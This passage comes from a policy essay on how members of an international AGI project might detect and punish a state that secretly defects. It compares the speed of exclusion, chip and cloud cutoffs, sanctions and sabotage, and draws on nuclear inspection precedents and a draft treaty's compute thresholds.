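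An alarm is more convincing if there was already good reason for suspicion. If the member had a 5 per cent chance of cheating before the alarm, it would have a 70 per cent chance afterwards. A second method of the same quality would help even more: alarms from both would raise the probability of cheating from 0.5 to 91 per cent. However, the two methods have to make their mistakes independently. Two agencies that misread the same shipping records would provide little more evidence than one. Requiring both alarms would also reduce the share of violators caught from 90 to 81 per cent, and waiting for the second could take months.

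More evidence may not settle how much doubt a government should accept. In 1963, American and Soviet negotiators disagreed over how many inspections a complete nuclear test ban would need. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, and inspections that reassured one side could also help it spy on the other. War on the Rocks argues that the number each side wanted was a political judgment about how much uncertainty it could accept. The two governments never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests.

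## Comparing how fast each punishment takes effect

Once the members believe an alarm, they still have to choose a punishment and wait for it to work. The response-time formula assumes that the punishment ends the bid and leaves the defector worse off, but few real measures do both. Expulsion and trade sanctions leave the defector worse off if its bid fails, but they don't stop it from training a model. Sabotage can stop a training run but does the defector little other harm. A chip cutoff only slows the bid, and does so gradually.

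### Exclusion from shared models and research

The other members can end a defector's access to new models and research within hours. How much this slows the defector depends on how far behind it is. In Gan's example, the follower starts six months behind and gets 80 per cent of its initial speed by learning from the leader. It needs about 12 months to catch up. If the others could stop that learning completely, it would need 30 months, because only 20 per cent of its initial speed would remain.

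A member that leaves with copies of the latest model and methods loses access only to what the others discover later. If the project exists to slow AI development, that may be very little.

The closest real case is American companies' effort to stop Chinese developers from using distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a more capable one. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites an Institute for Progress estimate that America's advantage in training compute would give it a lead of about 13 months without distillation. The actual lead is about half that, so even blocking distillation completely would eventually set China back by only six or seven months.

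Some effects of the distillation crackdown may come quickly. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that it would hurt certain laboratories sooner than a loss of computing power would, because they use distillation to improve models between major releases. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* cites an unnamed source who partly blames the crackdown for the delay of GLM-5.5, the next flagship model from the Chinese company Zhipu. Zhipu has meanwhile released an update of a smaller model, which it says performs as well as much larger ones.

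### Loss of cloud access

A defector may rent computing power abroad or have machines in its partners' data centres. The US tried to cut off rented computing with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 and requires licences for some overseas data centres serving Chinese companies. According to VOA, some operators already serving these companies have until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue, and officials will review requests case by case. The rule therefore takes at least 90 days to affect their existing customers.

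The decision to restrict remote access took much longer. Data centres in Southeast Asia have rented more and more computing power to Chinese customers since the first American chip controls of October 2022, according to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. In 2024, the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026). The general rule on remote access came about two years later. Members of a joint project could draft such a rule in advance, but they would still have to decide when to apply it.

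The Institute for Progress estimates that remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's computing power, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. If research speed grows with the square root of computing power, as Gan assumes, losing a quarter of that power would slow research by about 13 per cent. A training run that needs a fixed number of operations would take a third longer.

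Individual companies could suffer far more. The Business Times reports that Moonshot, a Chinese developer that trains mainly on rented machines, expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing. But that prediction came from an unnamed source within days of the rule taking effect. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have large stocks of Nvidia chips to fall back on. A government determined to break out could requisition those chips, so its position would probably be closer to these larger companies' than to Moonshot's.

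Under Forethought's plan, a defecting US would lose more than China does here. Half the project's machines would be in the other founding countries, which could cut off US access to those machines without waiting 90 days. By the same square-root rule, losing them would slow American research by about 29 per cent.

### A stop to new chips

A chip cutoff stops a defector's computing power from growing but leaves it with the chips it already has. Suppose that without a cutoff, computing power doubles every six months and research speed grows with its square root, so that research speed doubles every 12 months. With a cutoff, both stay fixed. If a bid would take N months without a cutoff, then with a cutoff on the first day it takes this many months:

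(12/ln 2)(2^(N/12) − 1)

The table also gives the total time if the cutoff begins after three or six months. A defector with unused chips in storage would gain a similar delay.

| Length of the bid without a cutoff | Cutoff on the first day | Cutoff after 3 months | Cutoff after 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 7.2 months | 6.3 months | 6.0 months |
| 12 months | 17.3 months | 14.8 months | 13.2 months |
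| 24 months | 51.9 months | 43.9 months | 37.7 months |

An immediate cutoff delays a six-month bid by only about five weeks, but it more than doubles the length of a 24-month bid, because the longer bid would have relied mostly on chips the defector didn't yet have.

Doubling every six months is slightly faster than the recent global trend. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) reports Epoch AI's estimate of seven months, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of six to eight. With a seven-month doubling time, an immediate cutoff lengthens the three bids to 7.0, 16.4 and 46.1 months.

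The example leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up its own research. Suppose this speed-up depends only on how advanced the AI is, and multiplies whatever the chips can do. A bid that takes 12 months without a cutoff would then still take 17.3 months with one. But automation would make the original bid shorter, and a cutoff delays short bids only a little. If automation cut a 24-month bid to 12 months, the delay from the cutoff would fall from 27.9 months to 5.3.

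A cutoff could be more useful if the other members also resumed racing. Suppose they start level with the defector and their computing power keeps doubling every six months. In two years they would do as much research as the defector could do in 51.9 months. They would then be more than twice as far along as the defector, which helps only if two years is soon enough.

### What chip controls have done to China

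US chip export controls on China are the best available evidence of what a chip cutoff does, although China has never agreed to restrain its AI and the controls have never been complete. The US restricted exports of advanced AI chips in October 2022 and widened the restrictions a year later. In April 2025 it added a licence requirement for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the earlier rules, then relaxed it in July.

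Two months after the H20 restriction, Nvidia chips had become scarce in China and DeepSeek had put its R2 model on hold, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek's R2 is reportedly delayed as US export controls create a shortage*. But DeepSeek's chief executive was also unhappy with the model's performance. That August, Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) reported another delay, after the company failed to train a model on Huawei's chips. A cutoff can therefore cause trouble within months, partly because switching to other hardware takes time.

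It has been much harder to make China fall further behind. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. In November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware) reported a gap of six to seven months between a leading Chinese model and an American one, and suggested it might widen to nine.

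China might have caught up without the controls, so these figures don't show that the controls failed. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts America's computing power at roughly 16 times China's. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* suggests a smaller advantage, with 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 ending up in the US and about 10 per cent in China. Still, after four years of controls, Chinese developers remained close enough to the frontier that a defector in their position could be dangerous.

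Leaks in the controls explain part of this. According to the Institute for Progress, smuggled chips provide about a fifth of China's computing power, in addition to the quarter that its companies rent abroad. A joint project could probably prevent more leaks because it would have better records and more countries to enforce the rules, though it would also include more governments that might ignore violations.

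Stockpiles also delayed the effect. Huawei built up large stocks of foreign processor wafers and high-bandwidth memory in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei used much of this material in 2025 and will use the rest in 2026. Epoch AI also expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, about a third of them with stockpiled or smuggled memory. A member planning to defect could stockpile chips and parts too, unless the project limited how many each member could hold.

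China's production of AI chips is growing, but from a low level. Epoch AI expects Huawei's 2026 output to equal about 880,000 Nvidia H100s, against 23 million for Nvidia. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese memory alone, its output could stay near 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. UBS, quoted by Hindustan Times, expects domestic companies to supply nearly 90 per cent of China's AI processors in 2028. These forecasts are compatible, because China could make nearly all the AI chips it uses and still have too few.

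Even so, a state with a chip industry can keep adding to its stock of chips under a cutoff. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (range 1.8 to 4.8 million). Huawei's output for 2026 is roughly 30 per cent of the central estimate. If a defector could add that much every year, the 12-month bid in the example would take 15.8 months under a cutoff instead of 17.3, and the 24-month bid would take 42.2 months instead of 51.9.

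### A stop to parts and servicing

The others could also refuse to repair the defector's machines or sell it spare parts. This would eventually shrink its existing stock, but estimates of how long AI chips last vary widely. Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* reports an unnamed Google architect's claim that these chips last only one to three years. It also calculates a failure rate of about 9 per cent a year from Meta's 54-day training run on 16,384 H100s.

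If a defector lost 9 per cent of its chips each year and could not replace them, the 17.3-month bid would take 17.9 months and the 51.9-month bid would take 58.1 months. The delays may be even shorter, because Meta counted failures that interrupted training, and some of the chips involved may have worked again after a restart or repair.

Epoch AI considers three to six years a likely lifespan for AI chips, but there are examples of longer ones. The blogger Goedecke cites Google's claim that some of its AI chips are still in full use after eight years, and a February 2026 statement by the head of Amazon Web Services that the company had never retired a server with A100 chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2020.

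Companies sometimes retire chips that still work. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) points out that a chip loses its commercial value once power and cooling cost more than its output earns. A government trying to gain a decisive advantage would have little reason to switch off a chip just because it was unprofitable.

Most of the defector's chips would also be new, so few would fail from age during a short or medium breakout. If a stock of chips has been doubling every seven months, about 9 per cent of it is more than two years old. Epoch AI similarly says that the last two years of shipments would make up most of the world's computing power even if chips never wore out.

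Refusing to service chip factories would hurt a state that makes its own chips. China's main chip foundry, SMIC, is already expanding slowly, largely because it cannot get the best chipmaking tools, and a few smaller countries control much of the supply of these tools. But this punishment would mainly reduce chip production in later years.

### Trade and financial sanctions

Governments can impose financial sanctions quickly. Within days of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments froze roughly 300 billion dollars of the Russian central bank's reserves. The rouble lost more than a third of its value but regained it by the end of April. Trade measures took longer. The European Union's ban on seaborne Russian crude oil began only in December. Russia's economy shrank by roughly 1 to 2 per cent that year, grew again in 2023, and kept supplying the war.

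The wider record is not much more encouraging. Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and their co-authors studied about 200 episodes of sanctions, beginning with the First World War, and judged about a third of them at least partly successful. Many lasted for years. Such a count can understate the value of threats, because a threat that works may never lead to sanctions. A later dataset by Clifton Morgan, Navin Bapat and Yoshiharu Kobayashi therefore includes threats as well as imposed sanctions. It covers more than 1,400 cases from 1945 to 2005.

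Hardly any of these cases involved a state that expected to escape the sanctions within a year or two. A defector could also give its AI programme first claim on money, electricity and imported parts, so a recession might not slow the programme. Broad sanctions are better suited to punishing a defector whose bid fails than to slowing the bid.

How much an embargo hurts depends on the target. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in the semiconductor supply chain as the US. The same embargo might therefore deter one member but not another.

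### Sabotage and strikes

An attack on the programme itself is the only measure that could stop a training run within days. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that major powers may soon deter each other from destabilising AI projects because each will be able to sabotage the other's. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They say they are describing a situation that may arise anyway and proposing ways to make it stable, not calling for attacks.

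Nuclear powers threaten to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state would act before its rival's project succeeded. The threat therefore doesn't depend on being able to retaliate against a superintelligent opponent. Hendrycks and Khoja add in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that sabotage can deter even if nobody can prove who carried it out.

They think it is feasible for several reasons. The largest AI projects need huge data centres that give off a lot of heat and are hard to put underground. Most AI companies have weak security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best hardware for months or years. Defending against these threats would take time and money away from research.

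Hendrycks and Khoja recommend an escalation ladder, in which states begin with mild interference and make clear that harsher measures will follow. They would reserve the strongest threats for especially dangerous activities, above all letting AI conduct AI research with no human involvement.

One objection is that sabotage may not be a severe enough punishment to deter the target. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Iskander Rehman and colleagues point out that a state loses its programme whether it stops voluntarily or a rival destroys it, so it may as well keep going. David Abecassis makes a similar argument. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is still useful, because it forces the state to devote resources to protecting its programme, and because a state that continues after a warning reveals its intentions.

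The objection is strong when two rivals are racing. A failed bid leaves a rival as well off as if it had never tried (F = C in the earlier formula), so only an immediate response deters. The objection is weaker in a joint project, where a defector also loses its membership. Sabotage and exclusion complement each other because sabotage can stop the bid in time and exclusion makes a failed bid worse than not trying.

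Critics also doubt that states could act in time. Abecassis argues that AI might go from automating its own research to superintelligence in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put this at months or years. The AI Futures Project's median forecasts for a similar stage support their answer.

Jason Ross Arnold's essay for AI Frontiers, *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that states cannot see a rival's progress well enough to know when to act. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say that this is true of any race to superintelligence. Their reply is a fair defence of MAIM over racing without it, but it doesn't help members of a joint project decide whether an alarm justifies an attack. Those members would at least have inspectors, which rivals usually don't.

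In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether the threat of sabotage would be as reliable as nuclear retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja say this comparison is unfair because MAIM relies on disrupting a project beforehand. But a state still needs to know that its sabotage will work. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that security would have to be strong enough to stop terrorists and other non-state groups from stealing the AI, yet weak enough for rival states to observe and damage the project. A joint project that protected its model weights well would also be training its members to defend a breakaway programme.

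*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* also asks whether states could sabotage a project repeatedly. If each successful attack halts the defector's research for three months and the other members can carry out one every six months, the defector works about half the time. A bid that would have taken 24 months therefore takes around four years, but it still succeeds unless someone finds a way to stop it permanently.

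The danger of escalation is harder to answer. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that most historical sabotage happened in wartime and that destroying data centres would be a dramatic step for the US or China. Rehman and colleagues warn that bad intelligence could lead a state to attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for total dominance is itself aggressive, and that governments will see sabotage as self-defence once they understand the stakes. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. But Iran has no nuclear weapons, so the comparison gives little reassurance about an attack on China or the US.

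*Against racing to AGI* adds that such deterrence works only if states share certain beliefs, including that going ahead carries a serious risk of sabotage or war. It also predicts that any such regime will be temporary, since better chips and algorithms will make dangerous AI easier to build. Hendrycks and Khoja also accept a time limit, and want MAIM to last for some years, until states can verify each other's restraint. A joint project would have to build that verification before sabotage stopped working.

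### Adding up the response times

The table below adds up the three parts of the response time for each measure. Every row uses 1.5 months for detection, the average given earlier for monthly inspections that each have an even chance of revealing a breach at a declared site. The decision times are guesses that assume the members have already prepared. The long gap between the first chip controls and the rule on remote access suggests that these guesses could easily be too low.

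Exclusion is assumed to take effect after six months, roughly the interval between major model releases. Cutting off cloud access takes effect after three months, as under the American rule. A chip cutoff takes effect after 12 months, by which time the defector would otherwise have doubled its research speed. Withdrawing parts and servicing takes effect after three years, the low end of Epoch AI's range for the life of a chip. The figures for sanctions, sabotage and strikes are guesses.

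The last three columns compare the total with the short, medium and long breakouts described earlier. These average 6, 24 and 144 months, and the longest response times that deter are 1.1, 4.4 and 26 months. "After" means the measure takes effect after the average breakout. "Before" means it takes effect before the average breakout but too late to deter. "In time" means it takes effect soon enough to deter, if it also stops the bid.

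That condition matters most for the long breakout, where nearly every measure appears to take effect in time. Only sabotage and strikes could plausibly stop a bid by themselves, and repeated repairs could defeat sabotage. A chip cutoff imposed on the first day would reduce the defector's research over the first 4.4 months by only about 12 per cent.

The long breakout is also the one most likely to take place at an undeclared site, where 1.5 months is far too optimistic an estimate for detection. If the other members had a 20 per cent chance of finding the programme each year, detection would take about four and a half years on average. To deter the breakout, they would need about a 34 per cent chance of finding it each year, even if they could stop it the day they found it.

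If a member leaves openly, detection takes no time and every total falls by 1.5 months. Sabotage then takes effect in 1.5 months, which is still too slow to deter the short breakout. A loss of cloud access would take effect in 4.0 months, soon enough in the medium case, but it would remove only part of the defector's computing power.

| Measure | Detection | Decision | Effect | Total (months) | Short | Medium | Long |
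|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion from models and research | 1.5 | 0.5 | 6 | 8.0 | after | before | in time |
| Loss of cloud access | 1.5 | 1 | 3 | 5.5 | before | before | in time |
| Stop to new chips | 1.5 | 1 | 12 | 14.5 | after | before | in time |
| Stop to parts and servicing | 1.5 | 1 | 36 | 38.5 | after | after | before |
| Trade and financial sanctions | 1.5 | 1 | 12 | 14.5 | after | before | in time |
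| Sabotage | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.0 | before | in time | in time |
| Military strikes | 1.5 | 2 | 0 | 3.5 | before | in time | in time |

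## Choosing what sets off the punishment

The response times above are measured from the day a defection begins, but the other members can act only after an event they have agreed to treat as a breach. That event could be the defector gaining a capability, such as a model that can do AI research without human help. It could also be a precursor, meaning an observable step toward that capability, such as diverting chips.

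The members fear the capability itself, but waiting until a defector has it to respond may leave them too little time. In the medium breakout described earlier, a defector spends an average of 3 months on chips and staff, 12 on reaching the capability and 9 on turning it into dominance. The table shows how long after the event that starts their response the other members can take to stop the bid and still deter it. It uses the same invented payoffs (C = 1, W = 5, F = 0.2) and assumes that each stage ends at its own constant rate.

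| Event that starts the response | Medium breakout | Short breakout |
|---|---|---|
| The member diverts chips | 10.3 months | no such stage |
| It begins the forbidden research | 7.6 months | 2.1 months |
| It reaches the capability | 1.6 months | 11 days |

The 10.3-month figure is higher than the earlier 4.4 months because a bid with three separate stages rarely succeeds in its first weeks. Sabotage takes about 1.5 months from detection to effect. In the medium case, if the others waited for the capability before acting, they would have to learn of it within about four days, and a defector could easily keep a new model secret for longer than that.

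Using a precursor to defection as the trigger gives the other members more time to respond, but the precursor may have an innocent cause. The earlier the trigger, the more often it will punish a member that was not trying to break out.

### Acting before a weapon exists

Political scientists have studied the same choice for nuclear weapons. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, model a state that can arm and a rival that can attack first. If the rival can see the decision to arm, the threat of attack deters the state from arming, and there is peace. If the decision can stay hidden, the state may be tempted to arm and present the rival with a fait accompli. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence of arming.

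In a simplified game with invented numbers, a member either keeps the rules or starts a hidden programme, and the others have a 50 per cent chance of finding proof of such a programme in time. If they find nothing, they can still strike on suspicion. A strike lowers their own payoff by 1 and leaves an innocent member with a payoff of 0.6 and a guilty one with 0.2. Being overtaken would lower their payoff by 10, so they strike if they think the chance of a hidden programme is above one in ten.

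The member would cheat if the other members never struck without proof, and would keep the rules if they always did, which would make the strikes pointless. In equilibrium, the member cheats 18 per cent of the time, and the others strike 80 per cent of the time when they find nothing. Nine in ten of those strikes hit an innocent member. If the others lost only 0.5 by striking, they would strike at a one in 20 chance that the member was cheating, and 19 in 20 strikes without proof would hit an innocent member. Debs and Monteiro likewise find that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to fall on a state that is not arming. They illustrate this with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, after which inspectors found no nuclear programme.

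Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, model the problem over time. One state works on a bomb while another has imperfect information about its progress. If they cannot reach a deal, the observer lets the programme run and attacks only when success seems imminent. Both the programme's advances and the observer's discovery of them depend on chance, so the observer can be surprised by a finished bomb or start a war over progress that never happened.

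Bas and Coe prove in their appendix that once its opponent has the bomb, the observer no longer attacks. It settles in every period for a share p + c of whatever the two states dispute, where p is its chance of winning a war against a nuclear opponent and c is the opponent's loss from fighting. If p is 0.4 and c is 0.1, the observer accepts half. War would give it only 0.4, minus its own losses, so it has no reason to fight. A threat to punish a state once it had the bomb would therefore be empty. A threat to punish a defector from an AGI project would be empty too if the capability that set off the punishment also protected the defector from it.

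Bas and Coe warn that better monitoring can encourage a weapons programme. Something similar happens in the simplified game. When the chance of finding proof rises from 50 to 80 per cent, the others strike without proof only 29 per cent of the time, and the member responds by cheating twice as often. Its chance of cheating and winning rises from about 2 to 5 per cent. Once the chance of finding proof exceeds 83 per cent, the member stops cheating altogether. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* adds that a policy which discourages one state may encourage another, so a project with several members would have to check how a policy affects each of them.

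Both models are about war between two states. A joint project can also use milder measures, such as suspending a member's access to new models. Because suspension does the other members little harm, they would probably use it on weaker evidence and be wrong more often, but they could also reverse it.

Governments have acted on precursors before. States have attacked nuclear programmes more than ten times, and many of the targets were officially peaceful and under international safeguards, according to the introduction to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. Not all of those targets were necessarily innocent, but the attackers clearly acted before there was a bomb.

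### How nuclear inspectors set their deadlines

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) looks for missing nuclear material long before anyone could have built a weapon from it. It measures the material in *significant quantities*. One significant quantity is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive.

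The agency then estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into bomb parts, and sets its detection deadlines accordingly. Converting plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal would take about 7 to 10 days, and the IAEA aims to detect a loss of fresh material of this kind within a month. It allows three months for plutonium in spent reactor fuel, because a state would have to extract the plutonium first, and a year for low-enriched uranium. The deadlines reflect inspectors' limited resources as well as safety, since a state with the metal could finish the conversion well within the month.

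Even counting material leaves room for doubt. In 1994, a Japanese fuel plant could not properly account for about 70 kilograms of plutonium, nearly nine significant quantities. The plutonium had collected as residue inside the equipment.

The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran wanted the country's breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, to be at least a year. The US government estimated it at two to three months at the time. To lengthen it, the deal limited Iran to about 5,000 working centrifuges and 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium. Building the weapon itself would have taken additional time. If Iran objected to inspectors visiting a suspicious site, settling the dispute could take up to 24 days, which was short compared with a year.

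This calculation works because engineers know how much uranium a centrifuge can enrich, so they can predict fairly well how long a breakout with a known number of machines will take. The others can therefore use most of the year to respond. Nobody can calculate the time to AGI from a count of chips, and a defector might get lucky early, so a breakout that takes 12 months on average leaves the others only the 2.2 months calculated earlier.

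### Thresholds for AI

The most detailed attempt at similar thresholds for AI comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that the US and China would lead and other countries could join. Members would jointly restrain AI development but would not share a laboratory.

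The draft prohibits any training run above 10^24 operations, and any further training of an existing model above 10^23. Runs above 10^22 need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Members must place every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s in a declared, monitored facility. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limit operations instead.

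They set the main limit at 10^24 operations, slightly below what developers were already using. DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10^24. A single forbidden run would therefore leave a member far from a decisive advantage, and the others would have some time to respond. Forethought's limit of 10^27 is a thousand times higher. It would let members do much more useful work, but a member that broke it would be much closer to a decisive advantage.

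A significant quantity of plutonium stays the same from year to year, but the number of operations needed to train a model to a given capability has been falling by a factor of about three a year, according to research that Scher and colleagues cite. At that rate, 10^24 operations could train a model three years from now that would need 27 times as many today. A data centre can also switch from permitted to forbidden work within hours, whereas reactor fuel must be enriched further before it can go into a bomb, which takes much longer.

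The table shows how long an undeclared cluster would take to perform 10^24 operations, assuming, as Scher and colleagues do, that the chips run at half their peak speed in a low-precision number format. The last column gives their view of how hard the cluster would be to find.

| H100 chips | Time to 10^24 operations | Difficulty of finding the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | challenging |
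| 100 | 3.8 months | perhaps quite difficult if any smaller |
| 1,000 | 12 days | unclear |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | under 3 hours | easy |

Under the draft, a member accused of a breach has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the treaty's governing council then calls for a challenge inspection (a short-notice inspection of a suspected site), the member must open the site within 24 hours. This is fast for arms control, but a cluster of 10,000 chips could finish a forbidden run before anyone arrived, so the members would have to treat the undeclared cluster itself as the breach and not wait for evidence of the run.

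Members also file a register of their declared chips at least every 90 days. A member that moved 1,000 chips to a hidden site just after filing could finish several forbidden runs before the next register was due. The draft therefore requires 14 days' notice before any chips are transferred and lets inspectors watch the transfer.

Under the enforcement articles, the council can respond to a breach by demanding more monitoring, making the member give up hardware, calling for sanctions or recommending "Protective Actions", which range from cyberattacks to air strikes. Any member may also take Protective Actions by itself if it has "credible evidence" that someone is trying to build superintelligence or is about to. Except in emergencies, it should try sanctions and similar measures first. It must state publicly what it is attacking and when it will stop, and the council reviews the attack afterwards.

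Scher and colleagues also draft a rule that members will presume an unauthorised run that breaks the limits is intended to produce superintelligence. Members would not have to prove what a government was planning, which would often be impossible, but they would treat a careless laboratory like a real defector until the matter was cleared up.

### Rating the precursors

The ratings below are rough judgements, based partly on the draft's provisions and on how similar signs have worked in arms control.

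| Precursor | Earliness | Visibility | Innocent explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing chips | very early | fair, if every chip is registered | clerical errors, breakage, theft, illegal resale |
| Undeclared cluster | early | good for large clusters, poor for small ones | a laboratory that failed to register, secret military work |
| Withdrawal of staff | early | good inside the project, poor outside it | pay, visas, illness, a political quarrel |
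| Refused inspection | early or late, depending on when the others ask | complete | fear of spying, a dispute about the procedure |
| Training run above the limit | late | good at declared sites, poor elsewhere | a counting error, a specialised model without an exemption |

Missing chips give the longest warning but are weak evidence of a breakout. But chips are easier to account for than plutonium, because inspectors can check serial numbers one by one instead of weighing residue in pipes. The draft also counts a broken chip as working until inspectors certify its destruction, which removes a common excuse for missing chips. A model's weights are harder to track than chips, since a thief can copy them and leave the original in place.

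The size of an undeclared cluster suggests whether the failure to declare it was deliberate. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, 16 H100s are about what a well-funded university laboratory has. Failing to declare a cluster that small could easily be an oversight, but that explanation would be hard to believe for one with 10,000 chips. A government might still claim that the larger cluster was for weather forecasting or code-breaking.

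Changes in what researchers are doing can reveal a secret project. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Other members could notice if 50 of them left a joint project for unnamed jobs at home. But a government could avoid this signal by leaving its best-known researchers in the joint project and staffing its own project with people they had trained.

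Of the five triggers, only refusing an inspection is hard to do by accident. The members could treat the other four as reasons to request an inspection, and reserve serious punishment for a member that refuses one. An innocent member can then clear itself by accepting, provided the inspectors don't learn too much about its other secrets. But the members might be reluctant to ask. Scher and colleagues based their challenge inspections on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, and no state requested one in the convention's first 25 years.

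The draft limits such inspections to 20 a year in each country and requires the council's consent. The US and China could therefore each block inspections of their own sites, so it matters a great deal who can declare a breach.

A member could also announce that it is leaving the treaty. The draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the member must give up its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. The other members may still attack it afterwards if it tries to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues recognise that such provisions may fail. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in 2006, and sanctions did not stop its programme.

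### Creeping up to the line

A member may prefer to defect in steps so small that none seems worth a crisis. Thomas Schelling, who studied nuclear bargaining, gave the example of a child told not to go into the water. The child sits on the bank with its feet in, then stands up, then wades a little deeper each time nobody objects.

Iran's nuclear programme is a mixed precedent. The US left the nuclear deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions. In 2019, Iran exceeded the deal's limit on its uranium stockpile and then the 3.67 per cent limit on enrichment. It was enriching to 20 per cent in January 2021 and to 60 per cent that April, close to the roughly 90 per cent used in weapons. No single step brought back the United Nations sanctions, which returned only in September 2025, after Israel and the US had bombed Iranian nuclear sites. The other parties to the deal had less right to complain after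 the American withdrawal, so the case does not show what would happen if every party but Iran had kept its promises.

Whether a member can get away with a series of small violations depends on whether punishment can undo the earlier ones. Suppose the others lose 1 by punishing a member and 10 if it wins, and each violation raises its chance of winning by five percentage points. Each violation then adds 0.5 to their expected loss, which is too little to justify punishment on its own. If punishment reverses the effects of every violation, as seizing hidden chips might, it is worth carrying out after the third, when the expected loss reaches 1.5. But if the violations consist of research that nobody can take back, punishment can prevent only the next loss of 0.5, so the others may never punish.

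Members can therefore make creeping harder by adding up violations over time and imposing small penalties for small breaches. They can also set the line well before the point of danger, as MIRI's draft does, so that a member that creeps slightly past the line is still far from that point. The draft also bans research that would sharply reduce the computing power needed for dangerous AI, since better algorithms would let a member advance without crossing a limit on computing operations. The treaty's technical body can tighten the limits as algorithms improve, and its director can make urgent changes without waiting for the council, which last 30 days. The drawback is that a member can dispute a line that has just moved.

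The other members should also be careful about what they offer a member that has almost reached the line. In later work on nuclear bargaining, Bas and Coe find that states usually make deals either early, when a programme is rudimentary, or late, when it seems close to success. Late deals have to be more generous, even though the threat behind them is immediate conflict and the threat behind early deals is only sanctions. A state that expects a better offer later refuses the early deal and continues its programme. If the members of a joint project responded to every near-breach with new concessions, they would give other members a reason to move gradually towards the line.

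### Disputes about whether anyone crossed it

A critic of the AI Futures Project's Plan A argues that nuclear deterrence has a clearer trigger than any AI agreement could. Radar can detect a missile launch, and each side knows the other can detect it. The critic asks readers to imagine that a launch could instead be identified only by agreement among experts known for disagreeing. Under Plan A, the US and China would each be able to destroy the other's computing power, and each would have to worry that its rival might use an ambiguous research result as an excuse to do so. China might even gain from destroying both sides' chips if its economy depended on them less than the US economy did.

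The scenario includes such a dispute in 2031, when a Chinese company finds a promising way for models to keep learning after their release. Chinese regulators consider it safe, but American regulators want to ban it, and the two presidents threaten and bargain until China gives way. The critic objects that the plan has no procedure other than destruction for settling such a disagreement. The AI Futures Project replies that it left the structure loose on purpose and would welcome a better one, but that open research combined with mutual vulnerability would still be better than no deal.

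That reply doesn't answer the point about deterrence, but counting operations partly does. Experts may argue for months about whether a model is dangerous, but they have less to argue about when a cluster is missing from the register or guards turn inspectors away. Scher and colleagues' presumption about intent serves the same purpose by replacing a question about a government's plans with one about what its computers did. Members would still dispute what to count. For instance, a member could split a large project into many small training runs and claim that each was within the limit, so the rules would have to say when to add runs together.

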